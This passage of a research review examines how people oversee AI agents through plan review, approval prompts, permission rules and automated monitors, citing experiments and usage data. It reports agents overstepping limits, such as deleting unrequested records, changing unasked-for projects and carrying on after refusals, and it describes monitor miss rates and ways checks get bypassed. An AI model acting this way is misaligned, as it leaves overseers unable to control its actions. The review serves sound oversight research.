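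That last result shows the danger of counting only time. Even a reliable agent can delete the wrong 212 invoices in a few seconds, and redoing the task won't restore them. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

The model also assumes that people will recognize an error when they check. In the researchers' own preliminary study, participants missed an existing error in five of 40 trials, and in the Plan-Then-Execute experiment most people who supervised the Japan trip ended with a wrong result. If checks fail that often, adding more of them helps less than the formula predicts and may even do harm. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewer fatigue and finds that asking the reviewer too often can reduce safety.

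### Shared planning in Magentic-UI

Mozannar and colleagues evaluated Magentic-UI with both simulated and real users. In this system, the user can edit the agent's plan and must accept it before the run. The simulated user was a language model that commented on plans and answered the agent's requests for help. On 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of research and reasoning tasks, the agent alone got 30.3% right. Its score rose to 42.6% with a simulated user that ran on a stronger model than the agent's, and to 51.9% with one that ran on the agent's model but could see a human-written solution plan for each question.

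The comparison suggests that a user who knows something the agent doesn't is more valuable than one who is only smarter. It is much weaker evidence about plan review, because the simulated user did other things as well. The better-informed simulated user supplied the final answer itself in 18% of tasks, when the agent had given none, and leaked the correct answer in up to 6%. Mozannar and colleagues regard the gains as a lower bound on the value of human feedback, since real people can step in at any time. That holds only if people read as carefully as the simulated user, which doesn't skim plans because it is tired or busy.

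The study with real users had 12 participants and no comparison group, so it can show how people used the plans but not whether the plans improved the results. Participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting recipes and comparing aquarium ticket prices. Seven of them edited plans, usually to add personal preferences, and several found plans useful for this. Five thought the plans were wordy or put several ideas into one step. Three were disappointed that the system didn't incorporate their changes, and three found it excessive to have to approve the new plan after requesting a change.

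Some participants noticed a problem and let it pass. One saw that the agent was looking up aquarium prices somewhere other than the official site, which the participant thought defeated the purpose, and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Little was at stake, so letting it pass may have been a sensible way to save time. But an approval or a failure to intervene doesn't show that the person saw no problem.

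### How good the case for plan review is

The usual argument for reviewing plans is that a person makes one decision, can give it full attention and can change the plan before the agent acts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) adds that planning together establishes common ground and makes later oversight easier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists plan review as one of several complementary tools, along with flagging irreversible actions and redirecting agents during a task.

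The experiments support the part about early correction. Intermediate checks saved the most time when the error came early, and Zhou and colleagues point out that early errors often stem from poorly communicated goals, which a plan can expose. Chen and colleagues found a lower rate of problematic actions under plan-based strategies, which is consistent with this.

Most participants in the Plan-Then-Execute experiment trusted the flawed plans, even though they had only one plan to read at a time and could give it their full attention. One said they had "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". Plans written by language models are nearly always clear and well organized, whether or not they are right, so a reader can learn very little about a plan's correctness from how it looks.

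However, that experiment arguably tested plan review at its weakest. The participants had no preferences about the trip to Japan beyond what the request stated, and they knew no more about the bank account than the agent did, so they could only check the plans for mistakes. The people who edited plans in Magentic-UI were often adding things that only they could know, such as how they wanted something done. Software should probably check for technical faults anyway, since a program could easily have flagged a step that contained two transactions.

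For the invoice migration, this suggests that the manager could spend her time answering questions rather than looking for faults in the plan. She is unlikely to find a fault in a tidy three-line plan, but she knows that some suppliers deliver twice in a day. If the agent had used the plan to ask her how to recognize a duplicate, or what it must leave untouched in the old system, her answer could have changed the run.

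## Experiments in which people approve single actions or set rules in advance

The accounts manager could have stopped the agent from deleting the 212 invoices if it had asked her just before doing so, or if she had written a rule about deletions beforehand. Three experiments from the second half of 2026 measured how often people stop an unwanted action when they get a chance like this. The rate ranged from about one in seven to three in four, and much of the spread probably comes from how the researchers set up the task.

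### One dangerous command in a long session

Anthropic ran the largest of the three experiments to compare manual approval with auto mode, in which a model reviews the agent's actions. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the one shown in an ordinary permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

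The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused six that the reviewer allowed. The other cells of this table can be calculated from those figures.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
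| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, only 0.6 percentage points more than the reviewer alone. The testers caught only 5% of the commands that got past the reviewer, compared with 15% of those it stopped. The combined figure assumes that people would read just as carefully if they knew a model had already checked the command, which seems optimistic.

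Anthropic sells the product that won this comparison, and some features of the trial favored it. A tester with no project at stake has less reason to read a prompt closely than a developer whose own files are at risk. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the reviewer refused, and a reviewer that refused every command would have caught all the harmful ones. The trial also provides little evidence about requests like the invoice deletion, where the command looks routine and the danger comes from an accounting fact that only the manager knows.

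The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts the main conclusion that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make agents safe. But he notes that the automated reviewer would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting hidden malicious instructions.

### How much of the failure is fatigue

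The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. This is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester met only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized the dangerous command's position, which would have reduced this problem without removing it.

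Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it explains only a small part of the result, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Cutting the number of prompts might therefore return people to their early performance, which was already poor.

Evidence from real work points in the same direction but is harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people reviewing code written by agents approved more of it over time and wrote 28% fewer comments on individual lines. They may have learned that the code was good, given in to a growing backlog, or stopped looking closely out of habit. The paper favors habit because larger increases in approval tended to go with larger drops in commenting (a correlation of −0.56). It reasons that reviewers who had merely gained trust would have kept inspecting the code as thoroughly. That inference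 is not very secure, since reviewers would also comment less if the code contained fewer faults.

Fatigue can also affect later sessions, because an impatient click on "Always Allow" becomes a standing rule. In a small study of permission prompts, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants reported reading prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. Participants who always chose "Allow Once" weren't necessarily safer, since most of them didn't read the prompts either.

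People disagree about which actions are risky, which makes it harder for an overseer to reserve approval prompts for those actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* had reviewers label 125 agent actions, and their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.52).

### Rules that people write in advance

A standing rule avoids repeated prompts if it already covers the action. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well this works for people outside the software industry. The analysis covered 113 people, who each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day, from sorting email to preparing for a flight. Eleven actions were part of the assigned tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

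Of the 113 participants, 34 approved or denied each action. Another 44 worked with an automated reviewer that allowed eight actions and referred ten to them, including all seven that went beyond the tasks. The remaining 35 set four standing rules before the day began, choosing "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

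People who wrote rules blocked the least overreach, about 40%, compared with 54% for people working with the automated reviewer and 60% for those who decided every action. After adjustment for differences between actions and the order in which they appeared, the gap between writing rules and deciding every action was 20.1 percentage points (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between writing rules and working with the automated reviewer was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

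Most of the rules left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "automatically" for 10. There were seven chances for overreach per participant, or 245 across the 35 people. The "never" rules blocked 31 of these actions and the automatic rules let 15 run. Participants were asked about the other 199 and approved 133, which made up most of the 148 overreaching actions that ran.

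The next table shows how often people approved each action when they received a prompt for it.

| Overreaching action | People decided every action (34 asked) | Reviewer referred the action (44 asked) | Person's own rule was "ask" (23–31 asked) |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
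| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Nearly everyone was happy for the assistant to call the airport, and a person who approves an unrequested action has, in a sense, now requested it. But the pattern remains when the phone call is excluded, with people approving 32% of the overreach when they decided every action and 61% when their own rule was "ask". Some people also contradicted what they had said before the simulated day about how they would want the assistant to handle similar actions. In 56 cases, someone had answered "never" but later chose an "ask" rule that covered the action, and in 24 of those cases they approved it.

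The right-hand column somewhat exaggerates the difference because it excludes anyone who chose "never". For private messages, 23 people got a prompt and 17 of them (74%) said yes. Ten others had forbidden access and two had allowed it automatically. The assistant read the messages of 19 of all 35 people (54%), still more than the 35% among people who decided every action. Yan can't say why people with rules approved more. Having written a rule may have made them feel protected, although they rated their control about as high as everyone else did.

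Participants may have been sensible to choose "ask" so often, given such broad categories. Choosing "never" for all four would have blocked all seven overreaching actions, but also six of the eleven actions that the tasks required, including the ride to the airport. A narrower rule, such as one that allows messages only to known recipients, would block fewer required actions. Breadth doesn't explain every choice, though. Both private-data actions in the simulation were overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing the tasks required, yet 23 of 35 people, who couldn't know which actions would come up, chose "ask".

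Writing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. The total time, including writing the rules, was 129 seconds instead of 142, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The savings would probably grow over weeks of use, since people write the rules once but receive prompts every day.

Yan's experiment took about eleven minutes, and no one's money or data was at stake. Yan also added people to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment. In the original random sample, which had only 16 rule-writers, the gap was larger (25.0 points, 95% interval 9.8 to 40.2). Because the three designs differ in several ways, the result doesn't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules.

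In a real product, software would also have to decide which rule applies to which tool. In the experiment, Yan set these assignments by hand. In a separate test of a model that assigned rules automatically, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered.

In the invoice migration, a rule to "ask before deleting" would have protected less than it sounds. In Yan's study, 59% of the people who had told the assistant to ask before deleting anything then let it permanently delete an old timesheet they had never mentioned.

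### Permitted steps that complete a forbidden whole

In both experiments described so far, a careful reader could recognize the unwanted action from the prompt and the task, but sometimes the prompt shows nothing wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) calls a violation local if the proposed action itself reveals it, as a payment to a forbidden recipient does, and cumulative if a person can recognize it only by connecting the action with earlier steps.

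In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent wrongly copies the individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. But if the user approves, the auditor receives the detailed records that the user wanted to withhold. A rule such as "allow email to the auditor" would let the agent send the same file without asking.

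Hossain and colleagues built an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger to make such connections visible. It shows the user's original restriction word for word, the exact action, and a single statement of what the action would do in light of the earlier steps. In the invoice example, the statement is that the attachment contains raw invoice rows and the agent is about to send it to the auditor. The screen highlights the relevant earlier steps, which the user can open to check. It doesn't indicate whether the action breaks the rule, so the user still has to decide.

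They compared it with three simpler screens in an experiment with 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per screen. Each person made 12 decisions, six on harmless requests and six on requests that broke the user's restriction, some locally and some cumulatively.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
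| Exact action and its details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The above, plus the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts as the full log, with a composed statement of consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the full log than with the short description, and another 8.3 points lower when the screen arranged the same facts around the consequence. Adjusting for differences between people and scenarios reduced the second drop to 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. This arrangement probably helps, but the experiment was too small to rule out that it has no effect or slightly increases unsafe approvals.

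The composed statement's clearest weakness was with violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a chain that runs through several files, and that a diagram or step-by-step account might work better.

More informative screens also take longer to read. At the median times, 100 decisions would take about 27 minutes with the short description, 64 with the full log and 55 with the composed statement. Someone who receives a hundred prompts a day is unlikely to spend an hour on them, so the more informative screens seem best suited to a few important actions, such as sending files outside the company.

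### Tracing where a file came from

The composed statement is only useful if the software knows what is in the attachment. The ledger doesn't rely on the agent's description. A separate recorder captures each tool call and its effects, and software uses the record to track which data went into which file. When the agent writes a new file *z* from inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the new file inherits all of their sources:

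*L*(*z*) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ)

Here, *L* is the set of sources behind a file, and the formula requires the new file's set to contain every source of every input. If the agent reads the invoice rows and a contact list before writing report.csv, both become sources of report.csv, even if the agent used only one of them. If the agent later copies the file to totals.csv, the copy keeps those sources. The rule is cautious because omitting a sensitive source would be worse than listing an unnecessary one.

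Knowing the file's sources isn't enough in the invoice example, because a proper file of totals would also come from the raw rows. The software therefore also has to check how the agent produced the file and compare that with the user's words, "summary totals only". It returns "allowed", "violation", or, if part of the record is missing, "unknown". The "unknown" result helps an approver because an incomplete record would otherwise look the same as one with no violations.

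The statements shown to volunteers in the experiment were correct by design, so Hossain and colleagues tested separately whether the monitor could find violations. It flagged 107 of 120 prepared violations (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It also raised five false alarms on 120 harmless cases. It found 95% of the local violations and 86% of the cumulative ones. Its detection rate for cumulative violations fell to 60% without source tracking and to 20% without any record of earlier steps.

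They then let the monitor block actions without consulting anyone. Unauthorized actions took effect in 6 of 120 runs with one small agent model, down from 52, and in 7 with another, down from 58. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. When part of the record was missing, the monitor found only 64% of the cumulative violations, and blocking every unknown case reduced one agent's completion rate on harmless tasks to 77%. Gaps in the record are likely in an office where the agent uses many outside services.

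The monitor also depends on the user stating their restrictions. When Hossain and colleagues removed the comparison with the user's restriction, the monitor detected only 38% of the cumulative violations and raised three times as many false alarms. The accounts manager never said that the old system had to stay unchanged. A ledger could have shown her that the agent was about to delete records from the old system, but there would have been no stated restriction to compare the deletion with.

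### Why catch rates differ so much

The experiments differ in how common the unwanted requests were.

| Experiment | Unwanted requests among those people decided on | Share that people stopped |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Anthropic's trial | One per session, sometimes after more than 50 ordinary prompts | 13.6% |
| Yan, people deciding every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45% |
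| Hossain and colleagues, composed statement | 6 of 12 | 76% |

When people search images for a target, such as a tumor in a scan or a weapon in a suitcase, making targets rare can by itself raise the share they miss from 10% to 30–40%, as Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Their paper brings together 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The usual explanation is that people demand more evidence before they report a target when targets are rare, while their ability to tell targets from other objects hardly changes. Earlier work found similar patterns in professionals and novices.

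A standard model from this research shows how strong the effect could be for approvals. Suppose each request gives the reviewer some level of suspicion. The levels follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for harmless requests and on *d* for dangerous ones, so a larger *d* means the reviewer can tell them apart more easily. The reviewer refuses any request above a threshold *t*. If a share *p* of the requests is dangerous, the threshold that produces the fewest errors overall is

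*t* = *d*/2 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/*d*

For a reviewer with *d* = 2, the best threshold is 1 if half the requests are dangerous, and the reviewer refuses 84% of the dangerous ones. If one in 50 is dangerous, the best threshold rises to 2.95, and the reviewer refuses only 17% of the dangerous ones. In 1,000 requests with 20 dangerous ones, that means stopping about three dangerous requests and refusing one or two harmless ones. With a threshold of 1, the reviewer would stop 17 of the 20 but also refuse about 155 harmless requests, which few people would put up with.

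The higher threshold is best only if refusing a harmless request is as bad as approving a dangerous one. If approving a dangerous command is 49 times worse, the best threshold is 1 again. For a command that would wipe a company's database, even that ratio may be too low. A reviewer who approves nearly everything may be saving themselves trouble while putting the company at risk.

The same model can help separate better judgement from greater caution. In the ledger experiment, people refused more unsafe requests as the screens improved, but also more harmless ones. Calculated from the pooled counts, *d* is roughly 1.3 with the short description, 1.6 with the full log and 1.8 with the composed statement, so the better screens seem to have made people more accurate as well as more suspicious. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so the 24.2% approval rate can't be applied to an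 office where perhaps one request in a thousand is. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to be the main danger there, and propose experiments that vary how common violations are.

Feedback also affects how often people miss rare targets. In one of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues discuss, people watching for road hazards missed more of the rare ones only when they learned after each trial whether they had been right. Approvals arguably provide this kind of feedback constantly, since the command runs and nothing bad happens. Other experiments mixed in short periods with many targets and told people how they had done. People stayed more willing to report a target afterwards. An employer could try something similar by planting fake dangerous requests and telling reviewers when they miss one. None of the three approval experiments tested this.

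Reminding people that some prompts are dangerous would help less if they miss rare targets because they have stopped paying attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and the researchers attribute the missed rare targets mainly to wandering attention. In that case, showing people fewer prompts might help more.

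The rarity of unwanted requests doesn't fully explain why people miss them. In Yan's study, people who decided every action saw the lowest share of unwanted requests, yet they blocked the most. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger counterexample. In that study, 303 people worked with agents on tasks such as choosing a job candidate or planning a trip, and an attacker had compromised the agent in every task. After an ordinary disclaimer at the start, participants noticed anything odd in only 8.6% of cases and could say what was wrong in only 2.7%. They were trying to finish a task rather than deciding on requests, and the researchers asked them afterwards whether anything had seemed unusual.

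A reminder next to each of the agent's answers raised the share who noticed something to 20.0%, and an alert that interrupted the work raised it to 25.0%. The exact differences are uncertain, partly because the paper gives two sets of group sizes. The alert helped most when people could easily check its warning. For a web search, the share who noticed something rose from 9.8% to 50%, but for a travel plan, which took more effort to verify, it rose only from 7.9% to 15%. People with technical expertise did no better than the others. Some participants who missed the attack said the warnings had made them trust the system more.

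People can also stop an agent without knowing what is wrong. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, had 22 people use websites with manipulative designs, such as boxes already ticked in the company's favor. Each person did half of the 16 tasks alone and watched a recording of an agent doing the other half. They could pause the recording, reject the agent's action by skipping ahead, or approve it by letting the recording play. When boxes were already ticked, 80% of people avoided the trap while overseeing the agent, compared with 33% while working alone.

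Tang and colleagues report that oversight helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows an improvement in ten, no difference in four and a worse result in two. Participants often ended a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. Ending the task protected them from some manipulative designs they hadn't spotted. When overseeing the agent, participants looked at less of each page and reported noticing fewer of these designs than when they worked alone.

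The unexpected behavior gave these participants a reason to look more closely, which approvers often lack. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 programmers checking a coding agent's finished work. The programmers usually found an error if it made the automatic checks fail, but if the checks passed despite an error, they often missed it and were still confident that the code was right. An approver is in a similar position, because the prompt appears before the command runs, when nothing has failed yet.

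## Usage data and interviews from deployed agents

The approval experiments didn't put anyone's own files or money at risk, whereas usage data come from people doing their own work, who can lose something if they approve the wrong action. But most of these data come from companies that sell the agents, and people in surveys and interviews may remember being more careful than they were.

### Approval rates for prompts and plans

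Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the model presents, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. An earlier Anthropic article put the approval rate for prompts at 93%. Neither article gives the number of prompts or the period covered, so the difference may not reflect a change in behavior.

Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through by reflex, and the 39% as a sign that they scrutinize plans more. Neither conclusion follows from the rates alone, because most single prompts are for safe, routine commands. Suppose 3% of prompts are for actions the user doesn't want. A careful user who refuses exactly those and a user who refuses 3% at random both approve 97%, but the second stops only 3% of the unwanted actions.

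The gap between prompts and plans could also arise without any difference in attention, because a plan contains several decisions and one bad decision is reason enough to reject it. If a plan contains 16 decisions and the user would accept each with a probability of 97%, independently of the others, they would accept the whole plan with a probability of 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%. They would reject the other 39% while judging each decision exactly as they judge a single prompt. Real plans aren't made of 16 independent decisions, but the calculation shows that the gap alone is weak evidence of a difference in attention.

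A rejection may also be milder than it sounds, because Anthropic doesn't define the term and the 39% may include users who liked most of the plan and asked for one more test. Some independent evidence fits this reading. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions that developers had recorded and published with their open-source projects. In 14.7% of user interruptions, the agent's last tool call was the one that presents a finished plan, although that call makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls. Baumann and colleagues infer that users often redirect the agent just before it starts changing code. However, about 69% of the sessions come from Claude Code, whose logs may record a rejected plan as an interruption, so the two figures may partly count the same rejections.

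Developers' reasons for stepping in also suggest that they mostly correct the agent's direction. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% cited a risky command the agent was about to run. Developers can spot a misunderstood task in a plan but rarely in a single command. They also know their own projects, which may help explain why they reject so many plans, whereas most participants in the Plan-Then-Execute experiment trusted flawed ones.

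People who approve an action often object later. In the Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat, users interrupted 4.5% of turns (a turn is one user message and everything the agent does in response). In another 45.7%, they let the agent finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. The second figure depends on a language model's labels, which Baumann and colleagues advise against taking at face value, but it suggests that much of users' oversight happens after the agent has acted. Correcting code late usually takes a few minutes, but restoring 212 deleted invoices might be much harder.

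### Rules and settings that remove the prompt

The 97% covers only the prompts that users still see. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt as of June 2026. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts an interpreter (a program that runs other code), such as Python. Allowing interpreters is almost as broad as allowing every command, because a Python script can delete files, send data or start other programs. A rule allowing Python could have let the invoice agent delete the duplicates with a short script.

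It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of users with a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule gave it almost no limits. If they are shares of users with a rule, about 24% of all users wrote such a rule.

Some users go further and turn the checks off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode and 62% of users have used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of internal users allowed every command beginning with "python". One person's settings always allowed a command that starts another Codex run with the checks off. The OpenAI users work at an AI company, so ignorance of the risks is probably not the main explanation.

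Giri and Raina published similar figures for Amazon's Kiro, based on one week of interactive command-line sessions.

| Measure | Claude Code | Kiro command line |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Tool calls that led to a prompt | Not given | 15.8% |
| Prompts that users approved | 97% | 97.1% |
| Sessions that started with checks off | 25% | 13.4% |
| Plans that users rejected | 39% | Not given |

At Kiro's rates, 10,000 tool calls would produce 1,580 prompts and about 46 refusals, or roughly 34 prompts for every action users stopped. The two companies' approval rates are nearly identical, which makes it less likely that they result from a peculiarity of one product. However, both companies published their figures while promoting an automated reviewer, so they had reason to choose numbers that make manual approval look tedious. OpenAI's published approval rate of about 99% doesn't belong in the table because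 it describes decisions made by the company's automated reviewer.

Users also rely less on approval prompts as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a study Anthropic published in February 2026. New Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of work steps to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, though people who complete 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start. An interruption may also come too late, because the median turn in SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions lasts about 20 seconds and a deletion can take less than a second.

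Some users turn manual approval back on for particular work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who normally uses auto mode but checks each tool call by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode for all his coding but checks any code review the agent writes himself before it goes to a colleague. These examples show that the choice of mode can depend on how much damage a mistake would do, which complicates any comparison between modes. Anthropic chose these customers for an article promoting auto mode, so their accounts are not evidence of how common such habits are.

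### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic made such a comparison using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured harm, with 0 for overwriting a scratch file, 7 for deleting rows from a production database and 10 for leaking a company's entire source code. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

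Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety system flags. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, including 63 serious cases, and the system flagged all 63. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, respectively, even though the two modes were equally safe. The real difference could also be larger than the reported one. Anthropic doesn't give the number of flagged sessions or the share of all sessions that the system flagged in each mode.

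The grading could favor auto mode too. The grader had to decide whether the user had asked for the action, and Anthropic's automated reviewer often gets this wrong. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went too far, the reviewer let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. If the grader makes the same mistake, it will overlook some of the harm the reviewer allowed. Anthropic doesn't report checking the grades against human judgement.

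Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode became the default only in August. If many of them behave like the engineer at Gusto, manual sessions include more work on production systems, where severe harm is easier to cause. But auto mode is meant for long runs, and longer sessions give an agent more chances to do harm, which could make auto mode look worse than it is.

The comparison is between auto mode and manual approval as people have set it up, including the commands they allow to run without a prompt. For example, a user in manual mode who had allowed all Python commands would have seen no prompt for a harmful Python script, while the reviewer in auto mode would still have checked the command. The comparison is relevant to the choice of a default, but not to someone who reads every prompt. Anthropic wrote that for such a person, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression".

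The result agrees with the trial in which 1,053 testers and the reviewer judged the same commands, which meant that neither had riskier work. This agreement makes it more credible that the reviewer stops more harm than a typical user does, but the ratio of 6.3 to 2.4 isn't a usable estimate of how much more.

### What practitioners say about their own approvals

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, typically for 30 to 45 minutes. They then used the answers to design a survey, which 115 people completed. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default (people could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, and one interviewee complained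 that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

In a later question, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, far more than said they read the requests carefully. Some people may count a glance at the important part as close attention. For example, 31.8% said they check which file the request names.

Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approve seven kinds of action without close review. They ran the survey in August and September 2026, recruiting through social media, referrals and a paid panel, and kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate and suspicious ones. Of the 203 developers, 64% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. This figure is high partly because it includes developers who often did so for only one kind. For single kinds of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive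 files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that approving a familiar command at a glance can be reasonable.

Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were hardly more careful about its actions. Among them, 61% often approved at least one of the seven kinds of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Wu and colleagues suggest that reviewing code and approving actions are different kinds of task, because a reviewer can return to a code change that stays on the screen, while an approver has to predict what a command will do, often in the middle of other work. Developers who routinely inspected line-by-line changes did report fewer unexamined approvals for four of the seven kinds, including destructive commands.

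Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after adjustment for how often and how long people had used agents (odds ratio 2.76, 95% interval 1.32 to 5.78), since heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more. Only 46 people knew of no problems, and a survey at one point in time can't show what causes what. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that warnings alone would make people read more closely.

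The two surveys seem to disagree about whether people adjust their attention to the stakes. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Wu and colleagues had developers rate how much independence they give agents in 11 activities, from documentation to security work. Average differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in ratings, while average differences between activities explained only 2.1%. Developers of safety-critical systems reported more unexamined approvals than other developers for six of the seven kinds of action.

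Both results could be true, because someone may check a deletion more carefully than a file read and still check it less carefully than a cautious colleague checks either. Most of the variation in the ratings (70.3%) was unexplained, and some of it may come from differences in how developers adjust to the stakes. In the invoice case, whether anyone examined the deletion closely might have depended more on which manager received the request than on the request itself.

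### Setting limits, watching and checking results

Practitioners oversee agents in other ways besides approving requests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 50.5% said they set limits beforehand, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent during its work, and 52.3% said they check the result at the end. Many combine these methods, though 40.2% said they sometimes let an agent run with little monitoring.

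Limits set beforehand typically keep the agent away from certain folders or commands. In the same survey, 61.7% of respondents would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it administrator rights. Only 23.4% would never allow deletion, though 69.2% said they were less likely to allow it than other requests. A limit can also be too broad for the task. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. Its permissions allowed those changes even though nobody had asked for them, much like the invoice agent with its delete rights.

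Another interviewee refused several requests from Codex, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on. It may have found an acceptable alternative, but the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If the accounts manager had refused the deletion, she might have meant that the agent should delete fewer records, or that it should leave the old system alone.

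Watching an agent is harder when it delegates. One interviewee said it was impossible to see what subagents were doing. In SWE-chat, the agent delegated to at least one subagent in 48% of Claude Code sessions. Among the survey respondents, 42.1% sometimes shorten or skip their review of the agent's displayed reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% said agents reduced their workload, but 58% found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents.

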